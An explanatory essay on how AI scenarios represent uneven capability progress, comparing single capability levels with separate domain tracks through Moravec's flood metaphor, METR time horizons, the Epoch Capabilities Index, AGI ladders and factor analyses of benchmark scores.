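# One capability level or separate domains: how AI scenarios represent uneven progress

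## What a scenario assumes when it gives AI one capability level

AI scenarios describe how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how it might affect work, security and politics. Governments, international bodies and independent researchers write them, usually in small sets, so that planners can test their plans against more than one future. Whoever writes a set has to decide how to represent what the AI systems can do. They can use a single capability level that rises slowly in one scenario and quickly in another, or a separate level for each domain, such as coding, scientific research, persuasion and robotics. This choice limits which futures the set can describe.

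### Scenarios and capability

In a standard definition from the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, a scenario describes one way the world could turn out, and the description has to be plausible and free of contradictions. Unlike a forecast, it attaches no likelihood to that future.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise gives no odds for its five scenarios. It also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies in each one. For an earlier set, in 2023, the office's staff picked five factors that seemed both important and uncertain and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

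The office scores capability, one of the factors, from 1 to 5. Capability means what the most advanced general-purpose systems can do when given a task. Adoption is a separate factor that covers how widely people and firms use AI and how much they let it do unsupervised. Impact is what then happens to jobs, growth or security. Separating these lets scenarios describe different economies with about equally capable AI, as two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", do. Capability in 2030 scores 1 in both. Adoption also scores 1 in Slow Burn, where legal liability, public opposition and unreliable systems hold firms back. It scores about 3 in Open Frontier, where businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

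In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, applications and adoption each move on their own timescale, and they expect transformative economic effects to take decades. But the choice between one capability level and several concerns only what AI can do, and uneven economic effects are poor evidence of uneven capability. In Slow Burn, for example, public hostility keeps AI out of some uses in hospitals, schools and courts, regardless of what the systems could have done there.

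### Levels, tracks and profiles

A single capability level is one number or rank that represents everything a system can do. A track shows how capability in one domain changes over time, for example how good AI is at coding in 2026, 2027 and 2028. A capability profile lists the levels on all the tracks at one date, such as "coding 8, science 4, robotics 1".

The real capability profiles of AI systems are uneven, which is usually called jaggedness. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines it as a pattern of pronounced strengths and weaknesses relative to humans. The comparison with humans matters because people are uneven too, but we don't find it strange that someone who can cross a crowded room struggles to multiply two long numbers. An AI system looks jagged when it is uneven in different ways from people.

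At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn this into arithmetic. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around that average). The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats people or falls short of them. They cap extreme values, at 3 for instance, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z values across all N tasks:

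J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above people at everything scores 0, and so does one that is equally far below them at everything. The score therefore measures jaggedness separately from overall level.

The DeepMind team illustrates the method with two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91. On these figures, the newer model is more able and more even across the two tasks. Some of that evenness is an artefact of the competition's 15-question limit. The older model already got about 13 questions right, so even a perfect score would have raised the mathematics figure only to 2.50.

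### The flood, the line and the frontier

The best-known picture of uneven machine ability comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which compares human competence to a landscape and computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorization are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. The water had covered the lowlands decades earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec, a roboticist, expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

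The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the scene. In his caption, which *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, elevation represents how hard a task is for computers, and sea level represents what computers can do. Moravec explained the shape of the ground by saying that humans are strong in whatever long mattered for survival and weak in things far removed from it, while the potential of computers extends evenly over all tasks.

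A single capability level is compatible with uneven results. This picture has only one water level, yet on any given date arithmetic is deep under water while social interaction is dry. Someone who has the map and knows the water level can work out the entire capability profile. The British scenarios have the same structure on a small scale. Slow Burn has a capability score of 1, and its systems outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity but remain weak at open-ended tasks and can guide robots only through repetitive jobs in controlled settings.

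Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used to draw intelligence as a line in his lectures. According to his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, people usually imagine that line running from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky instead put mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, with much more line to the right. He argued that Einstein's brain has the same parts as the village idiot's, and that a chimp could not tell the two people apart. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. They disagreed about the spacing of the points, but in Yudkowsky's account neither of them questioned whether intelligence belongs on a line at all.

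The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the same single scale of intelligence to a wider audience in a 2015 talk. In a passage that Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, AI takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, then passes the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later. Once a writer accepts this scale, the main thing left to vary is how fast AI moves along it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains a "slow takeoff", meaning a gradual passage from below human ability to above it, with an imaginary IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, though it warns in capital letters that IQ does not work like this. In a "fast takeoff", progress suddenly accelerates somewhere around the human level.

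The line and the flood both give AI one capability level, but taken literally they predict different sequences of progress. Moravec labelled the terrain with tasks, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom labelled the line with creatures, each of which has a whole profile of abilities. Bostrom put mouse-level AI at the start of the journey and described it as able to get around a cluttered environment as well as a mouse can. Moravec put locomotion on a peak, among the last tasks the flood would reach.

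A chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, labels AI systems in the same way. GPT-2 is a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, with an automated AI researcher further up the line. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, calls this the epitome of an "anti-jagged" view. That is a fair criticism of the labels, because a system at the level of a high schooler should have roughly a high schooler's mix of strengths, and GPT-4 did not. It is a less fair criticism of using one axis, since an axis marked with Moravec's tasks would not imply this.

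The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with GPT-4 that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the main results. On a product-innovation assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case, where the decisive clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction.

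Both assignments resembled the consultants' ordinary work, and nothing warned them that one was within the AI's abilities and the other was not. This is good evidence that people cannot infer what an AI does well from their own sense of which tasks are hard. The experiment showed that the AI's performance was uneven, but because it tested one model at one time, it could not show whether AI has a single capability level or separate levels in different domains.

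### The same-sequence test

AI can be uneven whether a set of scenarios uses one capability level or several, so a better test is to list the capability profiles each scenario passes through, in order and without dates. If the lists match, the set uses one level, and the scenarios differ only in how fast they move down the list and how far they get. If two scenarios can agree on coding but disagree on science or robotics, a single number can't represent them both, and the set needs a separate track for each domain.

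Suppose a writer scores three domains from 0 to 10 and invents two scenarios, Sprint and Stroll.

| Level | Coding | Science | Robotics | Year in Sprint | Year in Stroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2029 | 2033 |

The profiles are jagged, and the domains keep changing pace. Coding advances quickly and then slowly, science does the reverse, and robotics makes no progress for a while. This doesn't affect the test, because the writer still needs only one list of profiles and two columns of dates, and a reader who learns that coding has reached 8 can fill in the other scores. The score of domain i in scenario s at time t is fᵢ(Lₛ(t)). The functions fᵢ correspond to Moravec's map and are the same in every scenario. Only the level Lₛ, the height of the water, changes differently over time in each scenario.

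Now the writer revises Stroll so that slow laboratory work holds science back and somebody finds a cheap way to train robots. Stroll's 2030 profile becomes coding 8, science 3, robotics 4. When Sprint's coding was at 8, its science was at 4 and its robotics at 1. No row of the table fits the new Stroll, and adding one would not help, because Sprint is ahead in science and Stroll in robotics. A level that only rises cannot place either profile above the other.

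A crossing like this, where each scenario is ahead in a different domain, is the surest sign that a set of scenarios needs separate tracks. A matching coding score with different science scores is weaker evidence, because coding may have paused or reached the top of its scale. Two scenarios may both score 10 on coding and still fit on a single list, with the one that scores higher on science further along. If no scenarios cross, the writer can add up each scenario's domain scores and use the total as its level, because scenarios with equal totals will always have the same score in every domain.

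Faster progress in coding than in robotics does not by itself show that a scenario needs separate tracks for them. Any single history can be described by one number, the date, because each date corresponds to a particular level of ability in coding, science and robotics. Different rates of advance within that history show only that ability rises quickly with the date in some domains and slowly in others. To show that the domains can vary independently, one has to argue that science or robotics could have been at a different level when coding reached the same point.

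Moravec's own paper contains material for such an argument. Moravec estimates that from 1960 to 1990, ordinary AI programs ran on computers that managed about one million instructions per second (MIPS). Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines in return for free advertising. By 1997 Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, but only at chess. Ordinary AI and robotics programs had reached only about 500 MIPS a year later. Chess was ahead because sponsors had given it more computing power. If they had preferred theorem proving, success at chess would have come later, and the rest of AI might have looked much the same.

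This may not carry over to general-purpose models. One model now handles coding, chemistry and conversation, and a defender of the single level can argue that the same computing power, data and algorithms improve performance in every domain, so AI would pass through much the same mixes of abilities in every plausible history. Many scenario writers assume something similar. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) does so in its main scenarios but not in its variants. Toner instead expects that many combinations of abilities are possible and could arrive in many orders, and concludes that the next 5 to 20 years could go in a drastically wider range of ways than smooth curves suggest.

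Several companies have been building AI models at the same time, with different data and priorities. Comparing their models is the closest we can get to rerunning the last decade to test whether one capability level or separate domains better describe AI progress. If models from different companies that perform equally well on coding also perform equally well on science, this is evidence for a single level that one company's history could not provide.

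## How one capability number is built

Comparing two companies' models on a single capability level requires first combining hundreds of test results into that level. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses the level in hours of human work. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses an abstract scale that resembles IQ. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have sorted AI systems into ranked, named categories.

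### Hours of human work

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes people three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does it. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

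To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

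METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. Fitting sets h and β to best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

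A headline number that gives only h leaves out β, the steepness of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time. With a fivefold gap, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. A second model with the same horizon and a steeper curve would complete more of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones. In practice, leaving out β seems to lose little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a formula with one shared β for all models predicted unseen results better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures.

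GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon doubled about every 207 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At this pace it grows roughly tenfold per year, compared with three- to fourfold before.

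The growth rate of the time horizon is more trustworthy than its value in hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is this uncertain because the model could do most of METR's tasks, few of the remaining ones were long enough to find its limit, and the lengths of the long tasks were more often guesses. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

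*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would double and the ratios between models would stay the same. A bias that grew with task length would not cancel out. For instance, the trend itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

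### What an hour on METR's scale means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, and that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean 27 hours of unsupervised work. A series of short jobs doesn't count as a long task either. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one.

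The measured time also depends on who does the task. METR's testers started each task without background knowledge, as a new hire or freelancer would. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. An AI system that can do a task that takes a contractor a day may therefore be doing only what someone who knows the project could do in an hour or two.

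The 50% success rate behind a time horizon mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and much less random variation between attempts at the same task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Two tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty for an AI, and the horizon doesn't show which is harder.

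Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Longer tasks were clearly harder across the whole set, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely changed with length. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nobody knows yet whether there are similar ranges among much longer tasks where difficulty barely changes.

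The number's largest omission is everything outside the task set. METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, unlike most jobs. Horizons also differ greatly outside software. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can still fail at tasks that depend on judgement. METR tried some of these for the November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

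### Ability and difficulty on one scale

METR times people on its tasks and uses those times to rank the tasks by difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, using only the test results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a close relative of this method to whole benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, use this formula for a model's expected score:

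score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's level, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with the level. A model whose level equals the difficulty scores 50%. METR's formula has the same shape, with log h as the level and log t as the difficulty.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0. The 90% score means the old model's level is 2.2, and the 10% score means the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2.2 above that level, at 4.4. If a new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its level equals that benchmark's difficulty, 4.4. The formula then predicts that it would score 99% on the easy benchmark.

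Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the levels, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. Because only the difference between C and D affects a score, the scale has no natural zero, and it has no natural unit either. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

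According to Epoch AI, the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced the original fitting method with one that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

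A score of 166 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), objects that the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Lewis is right that the formula alone can't establish whether going from 150 to 160 is "the same amount" of progress as going from 130 to 140. This matters little for ranking models, but it matters a great deal when someone fits a straight line to the scores and treats its slope as the speed of AI progress.

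One way to give the points some meaning is to convert them into METR's hours. Ho and colleagues found that a model's level accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, using this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the paper's own scale, GPT-4 has a level of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula converts these levels into horizons of about 4, 108 and 181 minutes, while METR measured about 4, 110 and 137. Two measures built from largely different tests therefore show similar progress. This is weaker support for a single capability level than it looks, because later models tend to do better on everything, so almost any two measures of AI ability will rise together over several years. A stronger test would check whether models with the same index score also have matching horizons.

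High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap by converting index scores into time horizons and comparing them with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its in-house research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion adds its own errors, so this doesn't show that METR mismeasured anything. But those errors would have to be large to account for a 33-fold gap, and the gap is in the direction METR itself warned about.

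### Three domains, one level

A formula like Epoch's can produce very uneven results from a single capability level. For example, three benchmarks might each have a slope of 1, with a difficulty of 0 for coding, 1 for science and 4 for robotics.

| Model's level | Coding | Science | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 73% | 50% | 5% |
| C = 3 | 95% | 88% | 27% |
| C = 5 | 99% | 98% | 73% |

At level 1, the model programs decently but is nearly useless with robots. This is a numerical version of Moravec's flood metaphor, in which the difficulties are the heights of the terrain and C is the height of the water.

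The domains also seem to progress at different speeds. Between levels 1 and 3, science gains 38 percentage points while coding and robotics gain 22 each. Between levels 3 and 5, robotics gains 46 points and coding gains only 4. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that progress had nearly stopped in coding and sped up in robotics, even though the model's level rose by 2 both times.

With unequal slopes, a rise in the single capability level can even change which domain has the higher score. Suppose coding has a slope of 0.5 and science a slope of 2, with the same difficulties as before. A model at level 1 scores 62% on coding and 50% on science, while a model at level 3 scores 82% on coding and 98% on science.

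The formula can't represent one system being better at coding while another is better at science. If system A has the higher expected score in coding, it must have the higher C, since both systems face the same difficulty and slope. But a higher C raises the expected score on every benchmark, so A must be ahead in science as well. This is true for any choice of difficulties and positive slopes.

Real systems can still have such results, and the index can then only approximate them. For example, on the benchmarks in the table, A might score 95% in coding and 50% in science, while B scores 73% in coding and 88% in science. A performs like a level-3 model in coding and a level-1 model in science, and B does the opposite. If the index averaged these levels, both would get a 2. The formula would then predict 88% in coding and 73% in science for both, which matches none of their four actual scores.

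GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are a real pair of this kind. Epoch also scores models separately on maths and software engineering. A maths score of 170 means that a model does as well in maths as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. Astra leads by two points on the overall index, so the overall scores don't show that Fable is ahead in software engineering. Fable's 3-point lead there is fairly small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

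Ho and colleagues saw the same thing in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper calls this weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths, and acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what AI models can do.

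When two models have different strengths, the choice of benchmarks can determine which one scores higher. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. An index with more coding tests could have put Fable first. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low overall even if it is very capable in its own field.

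### Ladders with named rungs

A ranked ladder uses definitions instead of a formula. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels based on how a system compares with people. OpenAI's ladder, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, defines each level by a new kind of ability.

| Level | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Chatbots: can hold a conversation |
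| 2 | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Reasoners: can solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate |
| 3 | Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults | Agents: can act for a user over several days |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1% | Innovators: can come up with new inventions |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Organizations: can do the work of a whole organization |

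Both ladders rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. Going from level 1 to level 2 may take far more progress than going from 2 to 3, so a scenario in which AI gains "one level a year" doesn't necessarily describe a steady speed.

The DeepMind ladder has five rungs, but it also accounts for uneven ability. It rates narrow systems separately from general ones, so the protein-folding program AlphaFold can be superhuman at its one task without counting as general AI. To reach a rung as a general system, an AI has to meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better on some and worse on others. In 2023 the DeepMind team rated the leading language models as Emerging overall, even though they were already Competent at writing short essays and simple code.

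This makes the general rating a rough minimum for most tasks, and it doesn't show which tasks are ahead. One system could be superhuman in chemistry and another in law, and both could still be rated Competent. Physical tasks don't count towards the general rating, so a breakthrough in robotics wouldn't raise it.

OpenAI's ladder makes a stronger assumption, that abilities arrive in the listed order. Suppose a system invents useful drugs but can't be trusted to run errands for a user over several days. Its best ability puts it on level 4, but it doesn't meet the requirement for level 3. One possible rule is to count only the highest level with no gaps below it, but that would put the system on level 2, and the rating wouldn't reflect its inventions. The DeepMind team warned that the order could matter for safety, since an AI that became skilled in chemical engineering before it became good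 at ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

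## Whether AI performance reduces to one factor

Epoch's index gives every model a single level and finds the levels that best match the scores. To learn how much a single level leaves out, researchers use principal component analysis and factor analysis, which psychologists have long applied to human test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and proposed that a general factor, g, contributed to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) says that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores. Most studies of AI models report a larger share.

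### From a table of scores to a factor

Both methods start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. A score of 60% may be excellent on one test and poor on another, so the analyst first converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the models' average on that test.

If models take only two tests, say coding and science, each model's scores are a point on a chart. If models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on it is essentially its average score. The second runs across the width and measures how much better the model is at coding than at science. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance and the second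 for 10%.

With more tests, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance, compared with 8% if the tests are uncorrelated. So finding that one component explains 80% of the variance mostly means that the average correlation between the tests is high.

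Principal components describe all the variation in the table, including luck and the quirks of individual tests. Factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. With one factor, the formula is:

z = λg + e

Here z is a model's standardized score on a test, g is the model's general level, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g. The term e is everything else that affects the score. If g is the only thing two tests share, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Two coding tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.9 instead, they share something besides g, and the analyst may add a second factor for coding.

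Deciding how many factors to keep takes some judgement. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only the factors larger than those found in tables of random data of the same size. With few models, chance alone produces fairly large factors, so a result of "one factor" can mean that the table was too small to reveal a second.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together the three accounted for 82% of the variance, and the largest accounted for only 33%. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance among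 77 models on eight tests, and three components for about 97%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell's team rotated its factors to line each one up with a cluster of similar tasks, which divides any general variation among the factors. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which implies that the first principal component explained at least 58% of the variance before rotation. Three factors also fitted the data rather poorly, as the team expected with so few AI models.

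*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. The data cover 12 tests and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the tests stand in for paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 tests. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

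Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before running the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance the tests share | Held, at 74.5% |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and removing date cuts its share by at least 15 points | First half held, at 50.5%; second half failed, at 14.9 points |
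| Tests of paid work have their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after removing date | Failed |
| Several factors predict tests of paid work better than a single average does | A clear improvement overall and on most of the four tests | Held with linear methods |

The 14.9-point result is a near miss, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The third hypothesis matters more for scenarios. Tests of paid work and exam-style questions ranked models in nearly the same order in this table, which gives little support for putting paid work on its own track. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four tests of paid work clustered on one of them, but that factor correlated strongly with another.

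Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 tests. The scores came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so this is only partly independent support for Zhu's result.

The highest figure is Krakauer's 90%, from 19 models on five tests covering knowledge, science, coding and two levels of maths. But Krakauer also found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, the coding test in that group, and MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test outside it. Some of the correlations are based on as few as five models, so the 0.04 is weak evidence that coding and knowledge are unrelated. It does show that a headline percentage can depend heavily on which tests have enough scores to be included.

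Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% from September 2024, when models began reasoning at length before answering. But the last group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would produce a first component of about 60% on average, so the 64% is almost no evidence that the factor weakened. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90%.

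*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger sample of over 4,000 open models and analysed their answers to individual questions from six tests. It compared six possible factor structures. Given one answer that a model got right and another that it got wrong, a structure with only a general factor assigned the higher chance of success to the right one about 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each test raised this to 95%. A structure with six unrelated factors and no general one did equally well on individual answers but fitted the relationships between answers worst of all the structures. This is good evidence that the scores reflect both a general level and something specific to each test.

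Kearns's (2025) thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a dominant factor across 19 reasoning tasks that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When the model took account of each AI's size and rescaled the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, that factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. However, rescaling without taking account of size gave almost the same split, so the rescaling seems to explain most of the change. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. Differences of 10 or 20 points between these studies are therefore weak evidence about AI.

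### A second dimension that separates developers

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component resembles a general capability level, since all its largest weights are positive, but it accounts for only about half the variance. This may be because the index's 39 benchmarks are more varied than most test batteries and include computer use, video and a factory-building game.

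Models score high on the second component if they are good at computer tasks and bad at vision and the hardest maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component is statistically borderline, only slightly larger than random data would produce. But it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and it resembles the newer split between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Ho and colleagues suggest giving each model several capability levels to see whether distinct components of ability appear.

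This second dimension is small, but it matters for scenario writing because it indicates that a company's priorities can put it ahead in one domain and behind in another, which a single capability level cannot represent.

### The shared upward trend

Newer models tend to beat older ones on every test, and this alone can produce a strong first component. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each test. If it accounted for 60% on all five, and the remaining variation were uncorrelated across tests, any two tests would still correlate at 0.6 and the first component would still account for 68% of the variance.

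Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend, leaving how far each model was above or below the usual score for its date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated. In Zhu's data, the same adjustment lowered the share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So the trend explains only part of the general factor.

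The adjusted figures may be too low, because real gains in general ability also happen over time, and adjusting for date removes them. They may also be too high for comparing leading companies. A small model is usually worse in every domain than a full-sized one from the same month, and Zhu's table has separate rows for the same model at different reasoning settings. Such rows strengthen the general factor without showing whether two companies with equal resources would end up with the same mix of abilities.

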